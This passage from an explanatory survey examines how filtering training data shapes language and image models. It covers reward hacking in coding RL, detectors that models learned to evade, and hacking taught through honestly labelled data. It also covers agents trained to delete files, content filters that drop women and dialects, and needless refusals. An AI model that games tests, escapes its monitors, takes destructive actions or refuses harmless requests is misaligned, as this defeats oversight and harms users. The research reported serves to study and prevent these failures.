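In the screened data, answers that replace the tests appear far more successful because the filter has removed most of their failures. Training will therefore favour replacing the tests, even though this does not help the model solve anything. A penalty keeps those failures in the average, so the advantage disappears. The numbers are invented, and Wong and colleagues did not measure this effect separately, but it follows from how they defined and removed cheats.

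The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In the first, the attempts had already persisted and grown under perfect screening, and shorter training gave them less time to turn into cheats. Chance could also explain much of the difference. If 40% of runs fail, three runs with different seeds will all succeed 22% of the time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper that came between the two studies, also warns about variation between training runs. Its best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and did not significantly increase reward hacking.

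The ten-seed result is the better guide to longer training, at least for this small model and this flaw. It shows that accurate labels are not enough if they cover only completed offences. A screening filter also has to catch attempts, including those in otherwise correct answers. Wong and colleagues therefore combine screening with a more sensitive detector and accept more false alarms. These false alarms bring back the problem of small groups, because honest answers are removed too.

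### Less pressure on the detector

The penalty formula also shows an advantage of screening. Its ∇p term raises the chance that an answer goes unflagged, which rewards the model both for behaving better and for becoming harder to catch. Screening removes this pressure when the baseline equals the average reward of the kept answers, but it still reinforces cheats that the detector misses, because they count as unflagged answers with a high reward.

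Wong and colleagues tested two kinds of realistic detector: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a judge, which is a second language model that reads the finished answer. When either one triggered a penalty, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models learned to escape detection. In three runs that used one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges that were not used in training lost between 30% and 34% on the same answers. Penalising flagged answers may therefore make detectors held in reserve less accurate, as well as the one in use.

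Fewer runs ended in reward hacking when the penalties early in training were large relative to the other rewards (a correlation of −0.65). In the probe runs, the model also changed more in ways that lowered the probe's scores when penalties were larger, but this relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.24). Penalties that rose with the detector's score and had twice the usual weight caused a different failure, in which 40% of the runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

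Screening with probes prevented the change that lowered the probes' scores, but some runs still ended in reward hacking because the probes had missed certain cheats from the start. Screening brought no benefit with judges. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening with probes, but not as a general replacement for penalties.

The researchers also tested screening on two other tasks. In the first, the model gave medical advice and could earn part of the reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. A probe with screening, a more sensitive threshold and easier training questions reduced this behaviour by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while performance fell by 1.2 points. In the second task, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its reward by inventing details. The same combination reduced reward hacking by only 9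 points, and the result was slightly worse with screening than with a penalty. The probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training, so screening could remove few of them.

### Answers cut off by a length limit

Developers also drop answers for being too long, which has nothing to do with safety. Training programs cut off an answer when it reaches a maximum number of tokens, and the unfinished answer usually fails its check. *DAPO* points out that a penalty can then punish sound reasoning just because it is long. When its developers excluded all the cut-off answers from the training loss, the AIME 2024 score rose from 30% to 36% and training became more stable. Reaching the length limit is a poor sign of bad reasoning, so dropping these answers removed more noise than information.

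The same paper later adds a gradual penalty for long answers. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing. Beyond that, the deduction grows steadily and reaches 1 point at 20,480 tokens, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. Adding this penalty to the other changes raised the score from 38% to 41%. Unlike masking, the penalty pushes the model towards shorter answers, and it starts to apply before an answer is long enough to be cut off.

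Zhou and colleagues tested what happens without such pressure. They used PPO, in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward and supplies the baseline. If the critic also learns only from finished answers, its prediction approaches m, and the formula does not directly discourage unfinished ones. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer.

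| Cut-off answers | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Kept for both the model and the critic | The reward collapsed repeatedly |
| Dropped for both | Finished answers improved, but almost all answers ended up cut off |
| Dropped for the model, kept for the critic | Highest overall reward and fewer cut-off answers, with a setback near step 160 |

The second row shows the problem described in the derivation. Training improved the average of the finished answers while the model finished fewer and fewer answers. This may be because longer reasoning helped the answers that still fitted within the limit but pushed others past it. A developer who watched only the kept answers would have seen steady progress.

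In the third row, the low rewards of the cut-off answers pull the baseline below m. If half of the answers are cut off and earn 0, and the finished ones earn 0.4 on average, the baseline is 0.2. The factor in front of ∇p is then 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which encourages the model to finish. This remedy would backfire for answers whose cheating went undetected when they were rewarded. Such answers usually earn more than honest ones, so keeping their original rewards in the baseline would push the model towards cheating, as in the earlier example.

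In a later comparison with three runs, two runs that dropped cut-off answers only from the model's training still collapsed. Zhou and colleagues had to change the critic's training further before all three runs stayed stable. The comparison of filtering methods therefore supports the predicted rise in cut-off answers more strongly than it supports this remedy.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, found that masking more of the cut-off answers made answers grow faster, settle closer to the length limit and become less varied. Performance rose quickly at first, then declined. Masking only selected cut-off answers, excluding those that were wrong or repetitive, gave more stable training and a better final result than masking all or none. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, reports that the developers of Skywork-OR1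 also tested masking and decided against it.

Dropping answers can still limit length if developers choose which ones to drop with that aim. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a method called GFPO, which samples a larger group of answers, keeps the shortest or most efficient, and gives the rest an advantage of zero. Long answers are then no longer reinforced for being correct, which can stop training from making answers longer without directly penalising length.

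Some filters unintentionally favour short answers. One technique discards a whole answer if the model being trained differs too much, at any token, from the version that wrote it. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the chance of keeping an answer falls exponentially with its length, assuming each token carries the same independent risk of failing this test. With a risk of one in 10,000 per token, the filter keeps 90% of answers with 1,000 tokens but only about 14% of those with 20,000. Difficult problems often need long reasoning, so the filter removes many of the answers that could teach the model to solve them. The paper proposes judging each answer by a weighted average of its deviations instead. This score depends little on length, so answers should no longer be discarded just for being long.

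## What a perfect filter leaves behind

Filters for cheating usually check the final result, but a model trained on the retained answers learns to produce every token in them, including the reasoning before the result. Wong and colleagues used a perfect screen during reinforcement learning, and it still let failed attempts at cheating through. Offline filtering, in which developers clean a fixed set of answers before fine-tuning, can fail even when every retained answer is honest.

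### An experiment with perfect labels

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to produce a cheating model from honest answers alone. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test. To pass every test, the model has to write in an exception for that one input, which the researchers counted as a hack. They then took three steps:

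1. They generated answers with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) that told the model to pass the tests, even by writing in exceptions. With this prompt, 28% of the answers were hacks.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem, kept an honest one where there was one, and checked the result by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt.

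On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. The increase depends on the changed prompt. When the researchers kept the encouraging prompt during training, the same honest answers lowered the hack rate. Without it, the model learns to respond to a neutral request the way it had responded to pressure to pass the tests.

Azarbal and colleagues also report that this training produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. The ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged hacking, which makes the comparison less alarming. A model trained on such data can learn to hack when told to, and this has less effect on its behaviour when it isn't told to. Training on hacks with the prompt removed produced the most hacking.

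### Reasoning that ends honestly

GPT-4o-mini wrote out its reasoning before each program. In the retained answers, 50% of these reasoning traces mention the tests, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% identify the incorrect test. One problem asked for a program that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test listed 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning trace points out the error and discusses adding an exception, but the final program is correct. This answer passes any filter on outcomes, and fine-tuning on it reinforces the reasoning about an exception along with the correct code.

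A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how this could raise the hack rate. Suppose half of the answers given with the encouraging prompt contain reasoning about how to pass the tests. The model hacks in 50% of those answers and in 6% of the others, which gives the observed 28%. Out of 100 answers, the filter keeps 25 with such reasoning and 47 without it, so the reasoning appears in 35% of the retained data. Suppose also that fine-tuning makes the model reason this way in 35% of its answers but does not change how often the reasoning leads to a hack.

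| Model and prompt | Reasons about passing the tests, before and after | Hacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely hacks, prompt removed | 10% → 35% | 10% → 21% |
| Same model, prompt kept | 50% → 35% | 28% → 21% |
| Already hacks often, prompt removed | 80% → 35% | 41% → 21% |

The first two rows match the direction of the results for GPT-4o-mini. The third matches the results when Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. In every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

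The assumption behind the table can't be entirely right. In the retained data, reasoning about the tests always ends in an honest program, so a model that imitated the data perfectly would never hack. The rise in hacking suggests that GPT-4o-mini learned the reasoning more readily than the honest programs that followed it. Training on the programs alone would test this directly, but the researchers did not report doing so. They confirmed the effect only on these programming problems and a multiple-choice version of them, and they do not believe it explains why leading models hack today.

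### Problems missing from the filtered data

A reader commenting on the post suggested selection as an explanation. On problems that are easy to hack, most answers are hacks and the filter deletes them, so the retained data come mainly from problems that are hard to hack. On those, talking about a hack without carrying it out may be the closest a model can get to hacking, so training on the retained data could still push it towards hacking.

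The researchers replied that choosing from ten answers had already protected the harder cases. If the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, a single answer has a 10% chance of surviving the filter, but the chance that at least one of ten independent answers survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The commenter had predicted, with 80% confidence, that choosing one honest answer per problem would at least halve the effect in other models. The researchers had used this method from the start, so the effect they reported already reflects it. They did not run the experiment without it, so the contribution of selection is unknown.

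Sampling ten answers largely restores the mix of problems, but not the mix of answers to each problem. Azarbal and colleagues describe their training and test problems as coming from the same distribution. Another commenter objected that the filter itself makes training differ from the test, because it removes every hack from the training data while hacks are still possible in the test.

### Traits that no reader can see

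The retained answers might also carry the tendency in a form a reader could not spot. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which closely resembles the perfect-labels experiment. A prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and the model then continues lists of numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A student model trains on the remaining answers without the prompt, and afterwards it sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

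*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises one explanation, in which the teacher's prompt has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. The student can best reproduce the teacher's numbers by learning a similar vector. By the same logic, a model trained on answers written under a prompt that encourages hacking could learn a substitute for the missing prompt.

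Azarbal and colleagues argue that hidden transfer can't be the whole explanation, because it should not reach a student built on a different base model, and their data affected several models. The evidence for that premise is divided:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between the Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.
- In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student improved by about 17 percentage points at counting letters after training on a better teacher's unrelated answers. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.
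- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between small models with different architectures. In the 14% of runs that beat every control, the median increase in the preference was 2.5 points. Between copies of one Pythia model, 97% of runs beat every control, by a median of 35.3 points.
- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers after training on a Qwen teacher's numbers. A Qwen student did so in 57% to 80%.

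The last of these papers also cites evidence that such influence reaches a different model more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. The reasoning traces are in ordinary language, and models from the same company may be closely related, so the results from other OpenAI models do not rule out a hidden component.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, a small add-on that holds the changes from fine-tuning, and that it disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did find it after training a whole model, though a very small one. It also mattered whether the test prompt matched the training prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in 13% when the test had none. The perfect-labels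 experiment included a test with the same neutral prompt as training, which made a hidden trait more likely to appear.

The visible reasoning still seems the better explanation, since half the traces mention the tests and a third state an intention to pass them. A hidden trait may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, which generated the data and showed the largest increase.

### A filter that passes on information

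A hidden trait could do more damage in an agent. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 short plans for tasks that did not require deletion, such as recording test results. They discarded every plan that contained a word such as "delete" or "purge" or the name of a destructive tool. They then trained a student on the remaining plans and gave it ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

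The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase came from the form of the plans, which were short and went straight to a single action. A control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format, chose destruction in 6.9% of trials. The results varied widely between three repetitions of the experiment:

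| Plans left after filtering, out of 400 | Student chooses a destructive action first |
|---|---|
| 64 | 59.8% |
| 127 | 37.8% |
| 245 | 8.8% |

The students did worse when the filter had removed more. Dang and colleagues suggest that the set of surviving prompts may itself carry the trait. The filter left plans for only 22 to 52 of the 60 prompts, compared with all 60 for the control teachers. Nobody could detect such a signal by inspecting the retained plans one at a time, because it would lie in which plans are missing. A second language model audited 1,200 retained plans and removed only one, and the student's destructive choices did not fall.

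The evidence for this explanation is weak, however. A teacher with a stronger bias mentions deletion more often, so the filter removes more of its plans, but the teacher may also pass on more of the bias by another route. Across ten conditions, the correlation between the share of plans kept and the student's destructiveness averaged −0.55, but the pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). With larger models, the filter kept most of the plans, and students still acquired the trait. A 32-billion-parameter student chose destruction first in 22.8% of trials, compared with 6.6% for the original model.

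The damage also appeared when the tools actually ran. In a simulated environment where the agent could investigate before acting, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the control student with the same format.

### Clean data that prevented cheating

Filtering worked much better in an experiment where nobody had encouraged the teacher to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as two program files. One file needs an expression that combines the given numbers to reach a target, and the other tests that expression. The model returns both files, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or disabling the test. Researchers can check exactly whether it solved the original puzzle.

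They first had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were cheats. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on these solutions and then trained them by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the most susceptible model:

| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Result afterwards |
|---|---|
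| None | Did not learn to cheat |
| All 15,599 solutions | Cheated in about 96% of its answers |
| Same data with the cheats removed | Almost no cheating, and about 78% of puzzles solved |

The filtered data gave the best true performance of any treatment tested. Penalties during reinforcement learning also reduced cheating while performance kept improving. A separate test supports the conclusion that the cheats themselves caused the harm. The researchers held the dataset at 2,000 examples and varied the share of cheats from 5% to 20%. Cheating emerged most slowly at 5% in all three models tested.

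Several differences from the perfect-labels experiment may explain why filtering succeeded. o4-mini cheated only occasionally, when it could not find a solution, so nearly all of the retained reasoning came from genuine attempts. The prompt also stayed the same between generation and training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had no strong tendency to cheat before fine-tuning, so filtering only had to prevent fine-tuning from introducing one.

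Khalifa and colleagues also tried the reverse of the changed prompt, a method called inoculation prompting. They told the model to exploit the loophole during training and removed the instruction at test time. This nearly eliminated cheating in the test, but true performance fell early in training and only partly recovered.

An imperfect filter can also help. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) used an automatic detector to remove hacked answers before fine-tuning. A small model trained on prompts with loopholes had a true accuracy of 5.7% in mathematics, compared with 48.4% after training on clean prompts. Filtering reduced the hacking and improved true performance.

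### A tendency the model already had

A clean dataset may do little about a tendency a model had before fine-tuning. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-32B on recorded agent runs, half of which contained cheating. For one version, they removed every cheating run. On 99 new tasks, that version cheated less than about 5% of the time. When a prompt told it to subvert the task, it cheated about 30% of the time, roughly as often as the model with no extra training.

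The researchers' own method, GRAFT, keeps the flagged runs but confines what the model learns from them to a separate set of added parameters, which developers delete after training. In this test, the researchers flagged only a fifth of the cheating runs and left the rest in the ordinary training data. The resulting model never cheated under the same prompt and solved as many tasks correctly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

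Each method had only one training run, and Ward and colleagues note that ignoring a user's instruction to cheat may not always be desirable. The comparison still suggests a use for flagged episodes. GRAFT needs examples of cheating to learn which behaviour to isolate, and a perfect filter would delete them all.

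## Content flags and rejected answers in the data of language and image models

The filters in those experiments targeted one kind of cheating, and the researchers could check the labels. A filter for violent, sexual or hateful material must classify hundreds of millions of images or web pages, and it makes many mistakes. Filters wrongly flag some people, subjects and dialects more often than others, so deleting flagged items lowers their share of the data, just as deletion made dense traffic rarer at the junction.

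### Image filters and the missing women

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, on hundreds of millions of captioned images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company removed graphic violence and sexual content before training. For each category, the team wrote a specification, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples and trained a classifier. People then labelled images that the classifier had flagged, which reduced false alarms. To find images the classifier missed, the team took known violent or sexual images that it tended to let through and searched for similar ones.

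The team set the threshold to catch nearly all violating images, even though this caused many false alarms, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

OpenAI measured the effect by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The second copy produced less explicit material, as intended. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy showed more men than women, but the second showed almost only men. OpenAI suggests that the original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased too.

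The filters used only the images, so the captions could serve as a separate check on the filters' effects. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to 47.8% of their combined uses. This average shift is too small to explain the near-disappearance of female chief executives by itself. The filters may have removed far more women from some kinds of image than from others, or the model may have generated the majority group even more often than it appeared in the data.

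OpenAI corrected the balance by giving some images more weight in training. Its example is a set with equal numbers of cats and dogs, from which a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Doubling the weight of each remaining dog restores the balance. To avoid choosing categories by hand, the team drew equal numbers of images from the full and filtered datasets and trained another classifier to guess which dataset each came from. The weight of an image is:

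P(full dataset | image) / P(filtered dataset | image)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 for the full dataset, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

This classifier must not learn the filter's exact rule. Every retained image is also in the full dataset, so a classifier that had learned the rule would give all retained images the same weight, and the balance would not change. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier built on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It could recognise the broad kinds of image that the filters had made less common, but could not predict each filtering decision.

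The weights brought the frequencies of both words to within about 1% of their original values. Fine-tuning with them also made the filtered model behave much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples. But if a filter removes most pictures of women on beaches, the extra weight goes to pictures of women in other places.

For its next image generator, OpenAI made the filters less selective. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this change enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women.

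The amount of data removed is a poor guide to the harm. OpenAI also deleted near-duplicate images, almost a quarter of the DALL·E 2 dataset, and human evaluators slightly preferred the resulting model. A filter can also have uneven effects without targeting sex or violence. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined a filter that uses CLIP to select image and caption pairs for training. The filter excluded more data related to women, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions, and often removed the largest shares of data from groups that were already rare. Even combined with a filter for explicit images, it let some sexual material through.

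### A single word on a web page

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied a much cruder filter. C4, a widely used collection of English web pages, leaves out every page that contains any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. A single listed word removes the whole page, just as a single safety stop can lead to an entire recorded drive being discarded.

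Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word. Filtering by the word list reduced C4 from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the retained ones.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 31% of the pages fell into largely sexual clusters. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

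They also used a model trained on tweets to estimate the variety of English on each page:

| Most likely variety | Pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These labels are unreliable for individual pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to check C4 pages that the same model had labelled as African American English. Even among pages labelled with more than 90% confidence, they found features of the dialect on only 23%. Many others contained lists of search terms and artists' names. The 42% is therefore better evidence about pages that resemble the dialect than about the writing of its speakers.

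The word list also changed the mix of features within the dialect. Omitting a form of "to be", as in "he running", was among the most common features before filtering but much less prominent afterwards.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested how similar filtering affects a model's behaviour. They applied four methods for reducing toxic language to GPT-2, an early language model, and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method multiplied perplexity on harmless tweets by 2.1 for White-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of GPT-2's perplexity on African American English to its perplexity on White-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400.

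Those two methods steer the model while it writes. Fine-tuning on comments labelled non-toxic is the only one of the four methods that selects training data the way deletion does. The model fine-tuned this way also strayed from the topic more often when prompts were in African American English. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and classifiers learn to associate the names of minority groups with toxicity because much real abuse targets those groups.

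### Newer filters, different mistakes

Recent audits find that filters differ in which groups they favour. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web pages that mentioned people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They grouped the people by gender and by whether their origins were Western or post-colonial. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

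| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The first two filters screen for harmful content and removed mentions of women more often. The last two screen for quality by comparing a page with texts that developers consider good. They removed mentions of men more often, and they removed far more text overall. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. By these figures, the word list alone would lower that to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%. A developer who uses several filters therefore has to measure their combined effect. The results cover only people well known enough to be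 in Wikidata.

Filters are more consistent on dialect. Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 filters were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English. But the dialect was already rare even in RedPajama-v2, a collection with relatively little filtering, where only 0.18% of documents were automatically labeled as containing it. The choice of sources may therefore matter more than the filters.

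*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters with three guardrails, which are models that check users' requests and a chatbot's answers for harmful content. The C4 word list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. All three guardrails showed the same pattern.

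These rates are high because the sample contained only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. This selection can also create false differences between groups. Suppose the word list flags 5% of the sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag a further 5% for the first group but none for the second. Among the flagged sentences, the word list's rate is 50% for the first group and 100% for the second, although it treats them equally. The study found that the word list flagged 99.3% of the sampled sentences about Central Americans, which does not mean that it would remove nearly all text about Central America.

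Two linguistics students also reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. One of the flagged sentences explained how to examine a wart. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the share of mistaken flags in ordinary use could be quite different.

### What drops out during human feedback

Developers can lose more language-model data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the preference model learns from people's comparisons of answers. A moderation filter may remove prompts before anyone answers them, and annotators may skip comparisons they find upsetting or can't judge. Developers may also reject some answers before fine-tuning on the rest.

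For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons concern abuse or self-harm. If annotators skip 40% of these and 2% of the others, the share of these topics falls from 10% to 6.4%. The annotators probably skip the hardest cases, so the 60 that remain do not represent the original 100. The preference model will score answers on these topics after training on less data about them.

Discarding items on which annotators disagree has a similar effect. When preparing training data for their own detoxification methods, Xu and colleagues removed comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had labelled toxic. Harmless comments in a dialect can fall into that range if only some annotators mistake the dialect for abuse. The paper does not measure the effect of this rule.

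AI companies rarely publish such effects either. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about filtering. They list DeepSeek-V3 among the models whose reports mention no filtering of harmful text. The report on Gemma, Google's open model, describes its filters only in general terms. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that several leading developers mention filtering harmful text from pre-training data, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it evaluated the result.

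OpenAI's account of DALL·E 2 is an exception because it compares models trained with and without the filter. The audits of text filters did not follow prompts or comparisons through RLHF, so they cannot show how much moderation and skipping distort that stage. To measure the distortion, developers would have to record what they remove at each step, by topic and type of request.

### Why rejection sampling favours easy questions

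The effect of rejecting answers is easier to measure in mathematics, where a program can check the result. Suppose a model writes ten answers to each question and the program keeps only the correct ones. If the model solves easy questions 90% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, an easy question contributes nine answers on average and a hard one contributes half an answer. If the two kinds are equally common, about 95% of the retained answers will be to easy questions. A hard question has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of contributing no answers.

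In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this bias in MetaMathQA, a popular training set that includes new answers to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most questions, but sampling produced no correct new answer to 51.1% of them. That level ended up with only 10.5% of these new answers.

The researchers then used the same 7-billion-parameter model to write three training sets of about 590,000 answers each. For the first, the model attempted every question the same number of times. For the second, it kept trying until each question had 40 correct answers or it reached a limit on attempts. For the third, it collected more correct answers for harder questions, up to 192 each, also with a limit on attempts. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests after fine-tuning.

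| Model | Equal attempts | Equal correct answers | More answers to harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

Correcting the bias helped the two weaker models most. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger ones had already learned most of what they could from these questions. When hard questions were favoured, all four models scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower on a test of school-level problems than they did with the same number of attempts at every question. The correction also took about 150 million attempts. Just ensuring that every hard question had at least one new correct answer helped little.

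Developers could similarly collect more answers to prompts on which a content filter rejects most attempts. But extra attempts also give bad answers more chances to pass. Suppose only 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are good, and the filter passes all of these along with 5% of the bad ones. About five of every six answers that pass will be bad. The method has the same weakness in mathematics, because the program checks only the final result and will accept a lucky guess.

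### Missing requests and needless refusals

Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Missing data could contribute to this. Suppose a developer has collected 1,000 requests that sound dangerous, of which 800 are harmless, and has written another 500 harmful ones to teach the model to refuse. Helping is the right response to 800 of the 1,500 requests, or 53%. If a moderation filter first removes 90% of the collected requests, helping is right for only 80 of the remaining 600, or 13%. A model that relies on a request's wording will then learn to refuse far more often.

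Some evidence is consistent with this explanation. All the detoxified versions of GPT-2 tended to change the subject after prompts in African American English. Xu and colleagues also mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Missing requests are a plausible cause of needless refusals, but neither example shows that they were the cause. Developers also train models directly to refuse, and penalties for wrongly flagged answers could make models refuse harmless requests too. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the flagged borderline requests and compare how often it refuses harmless ones.

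### Whether to delete harmful text

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree on whether developers should remove harmful text before pre-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxic text. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

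| Correction after pre-training | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The added 4chan posts made the uncorrected model more toxic but easier to correct. Strong steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, particularly the one trained on 4chan. A fairer comparison is between weak steering of that model and strong steering of the C4 model. The weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic (16.3 compared with 19.8) and its predictions of ordinary text worsened less. With supervised fine-tuning, however, the 4chan data lowered toxicity by less than two points. The benefit of steering was greatest when 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data and shrank at higher shares.

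Li and colleagues explain this by how a network represents concepts. When it represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the directions it uses for them must overlap. In a small artificial network, rare patterns overlapped more with others, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. If toxicity has a more distinct direction, steering can suppress it with less effect on everything else. The models that had seen more 4chan posts were also better at recognising toxic text, which could help a chatbot tell a harmful request from one that only sounds harmful.

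In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. In the last phase, a milder version sent flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. The researchers replaced the removed documents with cleared ones so that the model would still see a similar amount of science.

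On a test without multiple-choice clues, the filtered models did no better than chance on these facts, but they showed no loss on tests of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. A safeguard added after ordinary pre-training quickly failed, even when the further training used only Wikipedia text. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

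Both results can hold because the studies removed different things. A specialised laboratory fact appears in relatively few documents, and a model that hasn't seen it can't easily work it out. Abusive language can be made from ordinary words, and the model trained only on C4 still scored 41.4 for toxicity, even though the word list had removed many offensive pages. Filtering can therefore prevent a model from learning particular facts, but a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it.

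Neither study settles the question for all harmful text. Li and colleagues trained only two small models on each mixture, and adding 4chan posts also increased the total amount of data. The general tests in *Deep Ignorance* average over broad subjects, so they could miss a loss that affects only a small group or dialect, such as those Dodge and colleagues found underrepresented in C4.

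## Correcting the bias by reweighting

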